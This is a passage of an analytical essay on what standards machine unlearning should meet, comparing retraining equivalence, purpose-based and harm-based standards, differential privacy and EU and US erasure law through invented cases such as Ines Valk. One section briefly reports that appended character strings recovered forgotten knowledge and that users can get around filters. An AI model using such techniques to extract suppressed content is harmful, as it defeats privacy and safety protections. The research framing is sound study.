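*Position* replies that a goal can be well defined even if it is expensive to reach. Developers can use a stand-in, such as a copy of the model saved before it saw the forget set or a smaller model retrained without it, as long as they explain what it fails to capture. This is a reasonable rule for scientific claims, but it is less satisfying for Valk, who would have to trust that a small model's predictions about her resemble those a large one would make.

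Many unlearning methods also cannot reach the reference reliably. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* considers methods that use only the forget set, as gradient ascent and NPO do in their basic forms. It compares two models that learned from the same datasets in opposite orders and then received the same unlearning treatment, and measures their distance as the average squared difference between their predictions. For gradient ascent on a simple linear model, it proves that this distance eventually grows at least in proportion to (1 + ρ)^(2t), where t is the number of steps and ρ is a positive constant. If both models were within a distance τ of the same retrained model, they could be at most 4τ apart. After enough steps they are further apart than that, so at least one of them is not within τ of the retrained model.

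Too much gradient ascent ruins a language model, so the early effects of unlearning matter more than its effects in the limit. The researchers therefore also trained language models on the same four datasets in different orders and ran each method for a single pass over the forget set. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, gradient ascent lowered the average log probability of the unwanted responses by 14.9 when the model had learned them first, but by only 2.9 when it had learned them last. A developer who doesn't know the order of training can't tell in advance how much unlearning is enough. The result does not cover methods that also use the retained data, or training schemes like SISA that prepare for deletion.

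### Drawing the forget set

Even if retraining cost nothing, an example from Bogen and colleagues would still pose a problem for the standard. A developer deletes every document that contains a particular phone number and retrains. The new model may still produce the number, because it has learned from other documents what phone numbers look like.

A model that strings together seven random digits will produce a given phone number about once in ten million attempts, and nobody who reads it will know whose it is, so this alone is not very worrying. The risk is more serious if the remaining data narrows the guess. If the people in the first, second and fourth offices along a corridor have numbers ending in 01, 02 and 04, a model could reasonably guess that the woman in the third office has 03. The retrained model would make the same guess, so the standard permits it, though she would probably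 feel that her deletion request had failed.

CommonCanvas is a harder case. This image generator can draw Mickey Mouse although its training data held no unlicensed copyrighted picture of him, and Bogen and colleagues suggest thinking of it as a gold-standard model for that reason. If Disney asked another developer to make a model forget Disney's copyrighted pictures, a model like CommonCanvas would be the reference, so an unlearned model that drew Mickey Mouse just as well would meet the retraining standard.

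A defender of retraining can reply that the developer chose the forget set badly. The holiday photographs from Disney World show the character, so they belonged in the forget set along with the film stills, and a model trained without any of them could not have learned the character from those photographs. If so, CommonCanvas is a reference model for the wrong request and does not count against retraining as a standard.

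The reply is correct, but the difficulty then lies in choosing the forget set. After the holiday photographs, the developer has to consider children in home-made mouse ears, and then other cartoon mice. For Spiderman, Bogen and colleagues imagine a developer who removes everything about comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue, and the human form. That might well stop the model from generating Spiderman, but the model would lose far more than anyone had asked it to forget. Privacy requests raise the same problem. If someone asks a developer to delete pictures of her, the developer has to decide whether that covers family photographs and photographs in which she is walking past in the background. Even after deciding, the developer needs software to find the pictures, and the software will miss some.

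To decide whether the holiday photographs belong in the forget set, the developer has to ask whether a model could learn the character from them. The logical test was meant to determine this by using rules to identify which retained data supports the forgotten content. The retraining standard needs no such rules once the forget set is fixed, but the developer still needs them, or some substitute, to choose the set. Widening the set to include the photographs also weakens the argument from consent, because the people who took them licensed them for others to use and haven't asked for their removal.

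In Valk's case, the choice of forget set changes the reference completely. The figures in this table are also invented.

| Forget set | Chance that the retrained model answers yes |
|---|---|
| The newspaper article | 0.85 |
| The article and the charity page | 0.12 |
| The article, the charity page and all writing about multiple sclerosis | 0.01 |

If the forget set is the article alone, an unlearned model that answers yes with probability 0.12 has overshot, and the result Valk wanted counts as an error under the standard. If the forget set includes all writing about the disease, the same model has leaked, although the reference is now a model that is useless to anyone else with multiple sclerosis. The definition doesn't determine which row is right because it takes the forget set as given.

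### When the worry is the output

Some requests are hard to express as a forget set. Liu and colleagues describe an early unlearning project that aimed to stop a model from generating Harry Potter content, whether the model had learned it from the novels, blog posts or news articles. Likewise, the public health agency would object just as much if the model derived the nerve agent procedure from chemistry textbooks instead of the paper.

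*Position* insists on retraining but doesn't claim that the standard settles such cases. It holds that a correctly unlearned model should still answer if the information also appears in data the developer may use. If the developer wants the model not to answer even then, *Position* treats that as a different goal and recommends giving it another name and another test. This is a proposal about what "unlearning" should mean, so someone who wants retraining to be the single standard for every forget request has to go further and hold that the agency is entitled only to the removal of the paper's influence. Bogen and colleagues suspect that in many cases people who ask for unlearning mainly care about outputs.

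Even in Valk's best result, a model that passes at 0.12 will still tell about one user in eight that she has multiple sclerosis. If the developer instead makes the model refuse all questions about the health of private individuals, users learn nothing about Valk's health, and a refusal about her doesn't reveal a deletion because the model refuses for everyone else too. The retraining standard would fail that model because the retrained model answers such questions.

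## The case for letting the purpose of the request set the standard

The purpose-based view starts from the reason for the request. People want a model to forget something because they fear a harm or object to a wrong, so the model has forgotten enough when what it retains no longer makes that harm or wrong possible. A leaked diagnosis, a copied chapter and instructions for a nerve agent cause harm in different ways, so an inference that matters for one request may not matter for another. The retraining standard and the logical test can both measure something the person did not ask for. If a model refuses to discuss anyone's health, Ines Valk gets what she wanted, but the model fails the retraining standard. If a model can work out from reviews that the ferryman is the murderer, it fails the logical test, though the novelist probably has no right to keep her plot secret.

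Applying the strictest standard to every request works only if one standard is stricter than the others, and sometimes the standards require opposite things. If one were the strictest, a defender of a single standard could accept the argument so far and still recommend using that one for every request. The model would lose some harmless knowledge, but no request would fail.

### Purposes with opposite targets

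Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, argued that the definition of forgetting depends on the application, and claimed to be the first to do so. They studied image classifiers, not language models. When a developer wants to remove a harmful bias, the model should get the forgotten examples wrong as often as possible, because their labels reflect behaviour it should never show. For privacy, the model should get them wrong only as often as a model retrained without them would. A higher error rate makes the deletion visible to a membership inference attack, in which someone uses a model's behaviour on an example to guess whether it was in the training data.

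Suppose a classifier retrained without the forgotten pictures would mislabel 20% of them. An unlearned classifier that also mislabels 20% is ideal for privacy, but if the purpose is to remove a bias, it leaves most of that bias in place. Mislabeling 95% is close to ideal for removing the bias but fails badly on privacy. Neither target is a stricter version of the other, so the developer can't satisfy both purposes by choosing the more demanding one.

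SCRUB, the method Kurmanji and colleagues propose, can be used for either target. It trains a copy of the original model to match the original's outputs on retained pictures and diverge from them on forgotten ones, and saves a version after every round. The last version usually makes the most errors on the forgotten pictures, which suits removing a bias. For privacy, the researchers test that last version on fresh pictures of the same kind. Its error rate on these approximates that of a model never trained on the forgotten pictures, so they choose the saved version whose error rate on the forgotten pictures is closest to it. The developer therefore has to know the purpose before choosing which version to release.

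Valk and the public health agency disagree in a similar way. If the model is conspicuously silent about Valk, users could infer her diagnosis, but the agency has no reason to mind if users can tell that the developer deleted the nerve agent procedure.

### Five gaps between methods and aims

Bogen and colleagues arrive at a similar position from law and policy. They describe five mismatches between what unlearning methods do and what people want from them:

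- Suppressing an output does not remove the data behind it.
- Removing data does not guarantee that the model can't produce something similar.
- A model is not the same thing as its outputs, because a user's prompt can supply what the parameters lack.
- Outputs are not the same thing as the uses people make of them.
- Any method can destroy knowledge that nobody meant to remove.

The importance of each gap in a model's forgetting varies with the request, which supports separate standards. If a law requires a developer to delete someone's data, a filter probably won't meet that requirement, however well it works. The same filter may be enough for someone who only wants the model to stop printing a certain text.

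The difference between what a model outputs and how people use it matters most for hazardous knowledge. Bogen and colleagues imagine a user who already has a recipe for a toxic molecule but doesn't fully understand it. The model might explain the difficult parts, or give details of a single chemical reaction that is harmless on its own but completes what the user knows. Whether the output is dangerous depends on who receives it, so nobody can tell from the output alone. Context also matters in copyright, since a picture that closely resembles Spiderman may be lawful as part of a parody, but this depends little on what the viewer already knew about Spiderman.

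Bogen and colleagues conclude from this that each domain needs its own evaluation of an unlearning method. A researcher who says that a method helps with copyright compliance has to know what copyright law forbids, and can't support that claim with a good score on a privacy test. They add that some legal settings may require only reasonable efforts, so the amount of imperfection allowed can also vary.

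*Technologist Roundtable* (Gray and Smith, 2025) summarises a meeting of academics and data protection regulators that the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit organisation, held in July 2025. The discussion covered how to match safeguards to goals. If a developer wants to stop a model from reciting text for copyright reasons, the test should check for recitation, not summaries. If the developer wants to remove facts about a person for privacy, the test should check for those facts, even in wording that doesn't come from any existing source. A model that accurately summarises the detective story would therefore pass the copyright test, while a model that mentions Valk's illness in entirely new words would fail the privacy test.

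The roundtable is weak independent support, because two of the four academics Gray and Smith name also co-wrote the paper by Bogen and colleagues. The participants agreed that developers mostly relied on filters and were not yet routinely retraining models or editing their parameters to make them forget. At least one participant objected to relying on filters, arguing that because users can get around them, people should care about what a model stores and not only what it normally outputs.

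### Removing data and removing a capability

Liu and colleagues draw a simpler division, between removing the influence of data and removing a capability. They consider removing data influence often crucial for protecting intellectual property, and removing a capability more practical for safety. Their list of applications puts copyright and privacy under data influence, and preventing harmful outputs under capability. This supports having more than one standard, but suggests two rather than three. They also call the two aims intertwined, and the early project on Harry Potter shows why. It concerned copyrighted books, but blocking the content whatever its source is closer to removing a capability.

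*SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, sorts methods by whether their designers intend to remove knowledge or suppress its effects. It suggests that data protection law may demand strong guarantees of removal, while suppression may be enough for filtering harmful knowledge. A developer could use this distinction to choose a suitable method for each request.

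But methods designed to remove knowledge often seem only to suppress it. Ren and colleagues collect several findings about gradient ascent and related methods. Models that got a full question wrong after unlearning could still answer correctly when given only part of it. In one attack, adding strings of characters to prompts recovered 54% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge. Another experiment compared a model's internal representations of forgotten, retained and never-seen material about fictional authors. The forgotten material formed a distinct cluster, when it should have resembled the never-seen material if the model had really forgotten it. This suggests that the model still distinguished the forgotten material from the rest and had learned to respond to it as if ignorant.

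A developer who owes Valk removal may therefore be able to offer only suppression, unless it retrains the model. The purpose-based view could still be right about what she is owed, but its distinctions would matter less in practice. Ren and colleagues also don't fully separate the aims. Before they divide methods by intention, they define unlearning in general by closeness to a retrained model, which counts against a method that suppresses an answer the retrained model would give.

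### When a filter leaves a legitimate complaint

The most developed ethical argument for distinguishing kinds of forgetting comes from Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi (2025), in *Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget?*. They describe three conditions a machine can be in:

- It never knew something, or has forgotten it so exactly that it might as well never have known.
- It knew something and has forgotten it imperfectly.
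- It knows something but does not act on it.

These correspond to retraining without the data, approximate unlearning and filtering.

Aslam and colleagues' main example is an invented man called Dorian, whom anonymous forum users falsely accuse of fraud. The posts later disappear from the web, but a language model has already trained on them. Because his name is unusual, the model links it strongly to the accusations and repeats them even when people ask about something else. Dorian asks the developer to remove the link. The developer adjusts the model's parameters with an approximate method, while trying to preserve other information about him, such as his skill as a gardener. Aslam and colleagues think Dorian would plausibly expect complete removal, which current approximate methods can't guarantee.

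A filter would leave Dorian worse off in one respect, since the model would still encode the accusations. Aslam and colleagues compare this to a state that collects detailed records of its citizens' whereabouts and promises never to use or share them. Even if the promise were completely reliable, citizens could object that the state shouldn't have the records. Likewise, Dorian could legitimately object to a model encoding information about him without his consent, even if no user ever sees it.

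Filters can also require a developer to keep the information that someone wants gone. Bogen and colleagues mention that Facebook once tried to stop the spread of intimate images shared without consent by asking users to upload them to a separate tool, so that the company could recognise and remove them.

Aslam and colleagues decide which demands are reasonable using the principle that people can only be obliged to do what they can do. Nobody can reasonably demand that a friend erase an embarrassing memory, because people can't erase memories at will. But a developer can, at least in principle, retrain a model without certain data, so Dorian can ask a developer for exact forgetting. The principle shows only that developers can't dismiss this demand as impossible, not that they owe him retraining whatever it costs.

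The surveillance analogy also suggests why the purpose of a request matters. A filter that never failed would leave the public health agency with little to complain about, because the agency wants to stop people from making the nerve agent and does not otherwise object to a model that contains the procedure. Dorian would still have a complaint even with such a filter.

The three conditions do not determine how far the forgetting has to extend. Even exact forgetting of the newspaper article would leave the charity page about Valk in place. A consistency standard has to settle whether the inference from that page matters, so the defender of the purpose-based view needs something more specific than these conditions.

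### A proposed standard for each claim

None of these works sets out a full standard for each kind of request, but a defender could combine their arguments into a proposal like this one.

| | Privacy (Valk) | Copyright (the novelist) | Hazardous knowledge (the agency) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest protected | Control over what others learn about her | Control over copies of her protected expression | The safety of the public |
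| Baseline for comparison | A model trained without data about her | The text of her book | What the same user could do without the model |
| Who draws the inference | The model, or anyone who questions it | Usually irrelevant, because inferring the plot is not copying | A user who wants to cause harm, with the model's help |
| What counts as failure | The model makes the diagnosis easier to learn than the baseline would | An output reproduces her expression too closely | The model gives the user substantial extra help |

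Under this proposal, the model fails to meet Valk's request if someone can infer her diagnosis from the charity page, since the baseline model never saw that page. Naming the murderer does not violate the novelist's request. Whether the model meets the agency's request depends on how much its chemistry knowledge adds to what a determined user could get from textbooks and a search engine.

Every entry in the table is open to dispute. Anyone who thinks, like Bogen and colleagues, that a guess based on similar people can violate Valk's privacy will want a stricter baseline for privacy. To apply the hazard column, a developer must estimate what an unknown user could do alone, which is harder than checking an output against a book.

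### Choosing the laxest label

If the standard depends on the purpose of the request, a developer has a reason to classify each request under the easiest standard. Suppose someone asks for the removal of a memoir that reveals her medical history. The developer could treat this as a copyright request and stop the model from reciting the memoir, but leave her diagnosis available in paraphrase. Under the logical test or the retraining standard, relabeling the request would not change the result.

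Developers already decide which complaints deserve a strong response. Aslam and colleagues describe how Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, removed explicit images from its training data and retrained the model for version 2.0. Artists had also objected that the model had learned their styles from their work without consent, but the company left their work in the training data. GitHub's programming assistant Copilot sometimes produced near copies of public code, and the company added a filter that blocks exact matches instead of retraining the model. Nobody had required either company to give one complaint the same remedy as another, so neither had to misdescribe a request in order to treat it differently.

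Aslam and colleagues propose that developers publicly state which kind of forgetting they aim for and which goal justifies it. A developer who chooses less than exact forgetting would also have to explain why the complaint isn't urgent enough to justify the cost of a stricter kind. Aslam and colleagues want regulations to specify the required kind as well, so that developers would no longer choose it themselves. A public explanation would have made Stability AI defend treating explicit images differently from artists' work, but it would not have forced the company to change anything. The reply therefore depends mainly on regulators setting the requirement.

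A defender can also point out that uniform standards leave developers plenty of discretion. Someone still has to choose the rules for the logical test and the forget set for the retraining standard, and a developer could make the Valk request easier to meet by leaving the charity page out of the forget set. Purpose-based standards add another choice, but an outsider could probably spot a mislabelled medical memoir more easily than the omission of one page among billions.

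### One set of parameters for every request

Valk, the novelist and the agency may all be making requests about the same model. A developer can write three standards, but it usually has to meet them with one set of parameters, so a change made for one request can affect the others. Participants in the Gray and Smith roundtable said that removing dangerous information about bioweapons may make a system worse at science in general, or even at writing essays. Ren and colleagues report that a question about forgotten material can spoil the model's answer to an ordinary question in the same prompt. After thousands of requests, many ordinary prompts might mention something that the developer has made the model forget.

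Most of this damage would also occur under a single standard, so it isn't a reason to prefer one. Different standards also usually apply to different content. The developer can aim for the retrained model's error rate on questions about Valk and the highest possible error rate on questions about nerve agents, because few questions are about both. The conflict that Kurmanji and colleagues identify becomes unavoidable only when two purposes apply to the same examples. In those cases a developer can't just apply the stricter standard, and somebody has to decide which interest takes priority.

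Developers can also add a different filter for each kind of request without changing the parameters. But this doesn't help people like Dorian, who object to what the model encodes. It also fails for models whose parameters anyone can download. As Bogen and colleagues note, such a model can't enforce filters by itself, so protection depends on whoever builds a system around it. Developers of these models have to meet every standard through training, where the requests are most likely to interfere with one another.

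### Whether harm should replace the legal label

The hardest objection is that, even if purposes matter, privacy, copyright and hazard are the wrong categories. Bogen and colleagues find three goals within privacy alone. Someone may want her data deleted, may want the model to stop producing that data or something like it, or may want to stop people from using what the model learned about others to infer things about her. If a company trained a model on a patient's hospital records without permission, she may be satisfied once the company deletes them and retrains, even if the new model can still guess at her illness. That would not satisfy Valk, though she is also making a privacy request.

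Safety requests vary as much. Bogen and colleagues contrast data that is harmful in itself, such as intimate images shared without consent, with ordinary chemistry information that becomes dangerous only when combined. Removing the data from the training set is an obvious step for the images but not for the chemistry.

Requests labelled privacy and copyright can have the same basis. An artist who never agreed to let a company train on her paintings has much the same grievance as the patient whose records the company took. If the patient's complaint is resolved when the data no longer influences the model, it is hard to see why the artist's should need a different test just because her lawyer relies on copyright.

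This suggests setting the standard by the harm or wrong.

| Harm or wrong | Examples | What the developer must achieve | Does a surviving inference count as failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised use | The patient's records, the artist's paintings | The data no longer influences the model | No, if it comes from data the developer may use |
| Disclosure | Valk's diagnosis | People can't readily learn the fact through the model | Yes |
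| Copying | The novelist's text, public code | Outputs don't reproduce protected expression | No, unless the result is itself a copy |
| Capability | The nerve agent procedure | The model gives no substantial extra help | Only if it provides that help |

Aslam and colleagues come closest to this proposal. They want the required kind of forgetting to depend on how sensitive the data is, how much harm it could do and which legal rights are at stake. For example, they would demand nearly exact forgetting for requests about sensitive personal data, and would perhaps accept suppression for some public information. But they don't argue that harm alone should decide.

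Setting the standard by harm fits the examples better than setting it by label. It explains why Valk and the patient need different remedies, and why the patient and the artist may need the same one. It also makes the laxest-label problem less serious, because calling a medical memoir a copyright matter doesn't change what readers can learn from it. If a request raises two harms, the forgetting would have to meet both requirements, except where they conflict.

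Legal categories have practical advantages. Courts and regulators already exist to apply them, whereas under a harm-based rule a developer would have to judge whether a request was about disclosure or unauthorised use, and could choose whichever answer cost it less. A harm-based rule could also burden the people it is meant to protect. To show that disclosure would hurt her, Valk might have to explain to a company why nobody at her school should know that she is ill. To avoid this, the legal category could set a minimum standard that every requester gets without explanation, and evidence of a particular harm could raise it.

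## Privacy: which inferences about a person an erasure request reaches

A minimum standard for privacy requests would need to specify which inferences about a person a developer must block. The disputed inferences draw on information that the person never supplied, such as a public page written by somebody else or the medical records of other patients. If inferences from both kinds of source are compatible with privacy, Ines Valk would have no grounds for complaint once the developer had deleted the newspaper article about her, even if the charity page and a medical textbook together still revealed her diagnosis.

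### What a study can reveal about someone who stayed out of it

The mathematical case for tolerance comes from differential privacy, a standard for analysing data about many people without exposing any one of them. Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, explains it with a smoker called Mary. A study shows that smoking causes cancer, and Mary's insurance premiums rise as a result, whether or not her data was in the study. Dwork therefore attributes the harm to the finding rather than to her participation.

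In an invented example, the insurer knows that Mary smokes but puts every customer's risk of lung cancer at 5%. The study follows 2,000 smokers, including Mary, and 300 develop the disease, so the insurer raises its estimate for her to 15%. Mary was not among the 300, so without her the study would have found 300 cases among 1,999 smokers, or 15.008%. Including her record therefore changed the insurer's estimate by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, while the study as a whole raised it by ten points.

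Differential privacy makes a rule out of this. Let K be a procedure that involves some chance and turns a database into published results. It is ε-differentially private if, for all databases D and D′ that differ in at most one row, and for every set of results S,

Pr[K(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[K(D′) ∈ S]

The inequality looks like the one for approximate unlearning, but it compares the same procedure run on the data with and without one row, before anyone has asked for a deletion. Publishing the exact percentage would violate the inequality, because anyone who knew the other 1,999 records could use it to work out Mary's, so the procedure has to add some noise.

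*The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) describes an old survey technique that does this with coins. Each participant flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, she flips again and says yes for heads and no for tails. If the question is whether a teacher has a chronic illness, a teacher who has one says yes with probability 3/4, and a teacher who doesn't says yes with probability 1/4. These probabilities differ by a factor of 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1.

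If p is the true share of ill teachers, the expected share of yes answers is 1/4 + p/2, so if 35% say yes, p is about 20%. Someone who learns that a particular teacher said yes can raise the estimated probability that she is ill from 20% to 43%, which leaves plenty of doubt. But the survey also supports a 20% estimate for a teacher who refused to take part.

Dwork and Roth would not count that estimate as a breach, and the same reasoning applies to the 0.12 that the retrained models gave for Valk in the earlier example. They accept that people know more about a smoker after the study than before, but deny that his information leaked, because the study would have reached the same conclusion without him. A study can find even a conclusive link between a private trait and a publicly visible one without violating differential privacy.

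Dwork and Roth reject a stricter rule under which an analyst could learn nothing new about anyone, because no useful database could satisfy it. They imagine an analyst who believes that everybody has two left feet. Any useful database would correct this mistake and so change what the analyst believes about each person's feet. A rule against all such changes would end medical research, including research that helps the people concerned, as when Mary joins a programme to stop smoking after hearing about the study.

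This is a good argument for tolerating inferences from data about other people. It applies much less to data about Valk that other people published. Differential privacy assures someone deciding whether to join a study that joining adds little to her risk. Valk never made that decision, because a newspaper and a charity published the information about her. Her protection also depends on what counts as a row, which Dwork and Roth warn readers to check in any claim of differential privacy. If each document is a row, the guarantee weakens with every additional document about her, because the bound for k rows is e^(kε). The table uses ε = 0.5.

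| Pages that reveal Valk's diagnosis | How many times likelier the pages can make a model that states it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 12 |
| 10 | 148 |

If everything written about Valk counts as a single row, the bound stays at 1.6 no matter how many pages there are. The developer then has to find all of those pages, which is the same problem as deciding what belongs in the forget set.

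### Deleting what a person supplied

Cryptographers have also tried to define deletion itself. Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020), in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, consider a user who gives data to a company and later asks for its deletion. They compare the result with a world in which that user stayed silent throughout. The company complies if nobody could tell the two worlds apart by examining its memory and everything that outsiders saw:

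|Pr[D(real) = 1] − Pr[D(silent) = 1]| ≤ ν(λ)

D is any test for distinguishing the worlds, λ is a security parameter, and ν(λ) is an allowance that becomes negligible as λ grows.

This definition covers information that the company derived from the data. Garg and colleagues say this goes further than the GDPR, which they read as requiring deletion of the data only. They point to Article 7, under which withdrawing consent does not make earlier processing unlawful. That seems to let a company keep the results of the processing. But they warn that a processed version, such as a model that has memorised its training data, may encode most of the original.

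The definition also forbids the company from showing the data to anyone, even before the request, because outsiders would remember it. Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten*, object that no public bulletin board could comply, since people post messages there for others to read. Under their alternative, deletion-as-control, a company may use the data freely until the request arrives. Afterwards, its memory and behaviour must not depend on the data, except through effects the data has already had on other people. If Bob has reposted Alice's messages as his own, the board must delete Alice's posts when she requests erasure but may keep Bob's.

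*Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy* (Godin and Lamontagne, 2022) also separates deletion from secrecy. Cohen and colleagues reply that its definition is too permissive, because it lets a company keep anything it has already shared.

Suppose Valk wrote on a patient forum that she takes the drug, and another member quoted her. She then asks the forum to delete her account.

| Definition | What the forum must do |
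|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | It cannot comply if members can read one another's posts |
| Godin and Lamontagne, on Cohen and colleagues' reading | It may keep even her own post if its records show that someone read it |
| Cohen and colleagues | It must delete her post but may keep the quotation |

Deletion-as-control is the most sensible of the three for a forum, but it still allows someone to infer her diagnosis in one step. Cohen and colleagues openly accept this. They want to give people a say over how a company uses their data, whether or not the data stays secret.

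For a language model the gap is wider, because Valk never sent the developer anything. In the hypothetical world without her messages, the newspaper still prints its article and the charity still publishes its page, so a developer who kept both would satisfy deletion-as-control. The framework that Garg and colleagues use can treat the two pages as the data to delete, but somebody must first decide that they belong together.

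Garg and colleagues also had to exclude one kind of inference by assumption. In their example, a company uses a secret key to turn each user's real name into a pseudonym. A user registers, receives a pseudonym, opens a second account under that pseudonym, and then deletes the first account. The company can still use the key to recover her real name from the pseudonym on the second account. To avoid such cases, Garg and colleagues require the user to request deletion of everything she sent. Valk can't meet such a condition for pages she didn't write and may not know about.

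Differential privacy makes deletion easier still. Cohen and colleagues show that a developer that trains a model with differential privacy and then discards the training data can ignore later deletion requests and still satisfy their definition. Each person had almost no influence on the model, so there is almost nothing to remove. But the guarantee is for individuals and weakens as the group grows. If everybody in the training data asked for deletion, retraining would leave the developer with a useless model, whereas the differentially private model could work as well as before. It could still be used to infer Valk's illness from patterns in the records of patients who had all withdrawn. This should worry anyone who defends such inferences on the grounds that those patients consented.

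### European law and facts that give away other facts

The EU's right to erasure applies regardless of who supplied the data. Article 17 of the GDPR covers "personal data concerning him or her", which includes the newspaper article about Valk as well as anything she might have posted herself. Article 17 has exceptions, including for freedom of expression, legal obligations, the public interest and some research. How it applies to a trained model is still in dispute. Bogen and colleagues think it would be an extreme reading to require erasing a whole model because of one person's request.

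The courts have said more about search engines. In *Google Spain* (which Cohen and colleagues call *Google v Costeja*), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that a search engine may have to remove certain links from its results. Google now removes such links from results for searches related to the person's name but leaves them in results for other searches. The information was on the open web, so the ruling is evidence that privacy law can cover facts that are already public.

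In *Google v CNIL* (2019), the CJEU did not require Google to extend such removals to its sites outside the EU. Bogen and colleagues explain that the ruling also did not necessarily require Google to delete the underlying information. Within the EU, Google had to prevent users from reaching the links by searching the person's name, or at least "seriously discourage" them. Under both rulings, a determined investigator can still find the page. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a faithful definition would hide information from someone who makes a few general searches but not from someone with more time or background knowledge. They add that no existing formal definition, including theirs, measures effort in this way.

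The effort needed to infer something about a person matters a great deal. With a search engine, a curious parent at Valk's school has to find the charity page, notice the name of the drug and look up what it treats. A language model can do all of this in reply to one question that names her. If the rulings aim to stop a casual search by name from revealing such information, a developer does not achieve that by deleting the article while letting the model combine the other two facts. This is an argument by analogy, because the courts in the two search cases did not decide the point.

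The CJEU's decision in *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20) is closer to the problem of supporting facts. A Lithuanian law required declarations of private interests by people working in public service to be published online. *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data*, by the law firm Van Bael & Bellis, explains that a declaration could name the declarant's partner, and that a reader could deduce the declarant's sexual orientation from the name. The court held that publishing the name therefore counted as processing special-category data, the sensitive kinds that the GDPR protects most strictly. *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"*, by the law firm Matheson, quotes the test as whether data are "liable indirectly to reveal" sensitive information, which includes health.

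On this reasoning, the name of Valk's drug on the charity page is probably health data, even though the page never mentions an illness. Van Bael & Bellis conclude that people could oppose a publication that lets readers infer sensitive facts, unless it is strictly necessary. The judgment rejects the defence that each published fact is harmless on its own. Because it concerned publication by a public body, it does not settle what a developer must remove from a model.

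The law also provides a reason, which the logical test lacked, for cutting one link in a chain of inference and leaving another. Gray and Smith describe a dataset with two sentences, one saying that Lucy is going to John's house on Saturday and the other that John's house is in Washington, DC. Together they place Lucy in Washington, but only the first concerns her, so an erasure request from her would naturally reach that one. In Valk's case, the developer should delete the mention of her drug, which concerns her, and keep the textbook, whose account of what the drug treats concerns nobody in particular. This distinction is harder to apply to family facts, since Wyatt's parentage concerns both him and his father.

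The same case law probably doesn't cover statistical guesses. Like the name of the declarant's partner, Valk's age and job are true facts, and each slightly changes the odds that she has multiple sclerosis. If a slight change in the odds were enough to reveal something indirectly, nearly every fact about anyone would fall into the special category of health data.

Regulators have also had to consider when an entire model counts as anonymous, since data protection law does not apply to anonymous information. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, addressed this among other issues about AI models in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (December 2024). According to Global Relay's *EDPB opinion on AI models and use of personal data*, it must be very unlikely that anyone could use the model to identify, directly or indirectly,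 the people whose data went into it, or extract their data by querying it. Regulators are to judge this case by case.

The word "indirectly" helps Valk as long as the charity page is in the training data, because the model was then trained on her data. It does little for someone whose data the developer has entirely removed. A model could meet both conditions and still output a guess about Valk's health.

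### California and inferences that a company keeps

In California, a consumer could have rights over an inference about her without having the right to delete it. Bogen and colleagues report that the state's privacy regulators treat inferred information as a consumer's personal information when a company uses it to build a profile of her. But the deletion right in the California Consumer Privacy Act, as Garg and colleagues quote it, covers personal information that a business has "collected from the consumer". Read literally, that excludes a newspaper article that a developer copied from the web. It arguably excludes the inference too, because the company worked it out itself.

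Some jurisdictions also exempt information that is publicly available elsewhere, as Bogen and colleagues note. This exemption makes sense for a single public fact, which a user could look up anyway, but less sense for an unpublished conclusion that a model infers from several public facts.

Bogen and colleagues distinguish a stored inference from a capacity to infer. If a system has generated and saved a statement about someone's health, that statement is new data, and that person can reasonably expect its deletion. If the model could produce such a statement but hasn't, there is no record to delete, so Bogen and colleagues consider suppression more appropriate. This distinction helps a regulator match each remedy to something it can affect. However, it also means that even a generous erasure right covers only part of what Valk wants.

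### A remedy for everything built from the data

Regulators sometimes order a company to delete a whole model because the company obtained the training data improperly. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement. The idea is that the company should keep no benefit from data it had no right to use. Cohen and colleagues trace its adoption by the US Federal Trade Commission to a 2021 settlement with Everalbum, a photo-sharing app.

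If a company takes 50,000 patients' records without permission and trains a differentially private model on them, each patient who asks for erasure learns that her record had a negligible effect and that there is nothing to remove. But all of the model's information about disease comes from those records combined. Disgorgement removes all of it, including the model's ability to infer the health of people whose records were not taken. Cohen and colleagues therefore argue that differential privacy should not protect a company from disgorgement, though they acknowledge that other researchers have called differential privacy the "gold standard" for that purpose.

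European regulators can also act against unlawful training. They may impose fines, temporary limits or erasure, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's summary, *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*. People can also request erasure of data that a company processed unlawfully, as Velli (2024) explains in a commentary on the same opinion. But if the company has since made the model anonymous, and using it involves no personal data, the earlier breach should not make the later use unlawful. The patterns learned from the 50,000 records could then survive in Europe, whereas disgorgement would destroy them.

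Disgorgement is a broad remedy, but whether it applies depends on how the company obtained the data, not on what anyone can infer. It does not help Valk if the developer collected the charity page lawfully.

### The patient whose health a model guesses

The hardest case is Bogen and colleagues' example of the typed-in address, where the model still makes inferences about a patient's health after the developer has removed all of her data. None of the legal rights above clearly covers this ability.

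There are good reasons to tolerate such inferences. One is the argument from other people's consent, which also supports the retraining standard. Another is that the developer could not delete the pattern behind them without hurting others. Someone who describes numbness in her own hands and asks what might cause it needs the same medical knowledge that an employer would use to guess at an employee's health. No choice of training data can keep that knowledge for her and withhold it from the employer, but a rule about outputs can, at least roughly, if the model answers people who ask about themselves and declines to guess about named third parties.

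The argument from consent has a weak point, however, because Bogen and colleagues' version requires consent for the prompt as well as for the training data. The other patients can consent to the use of their own records, but they can't consent on her behalf to a stranger typing in her address. So the inference may be wrongful even on this permissive view. If it is, the fault lies with the person who asked, and retraining without anyone's records would be a strange response.

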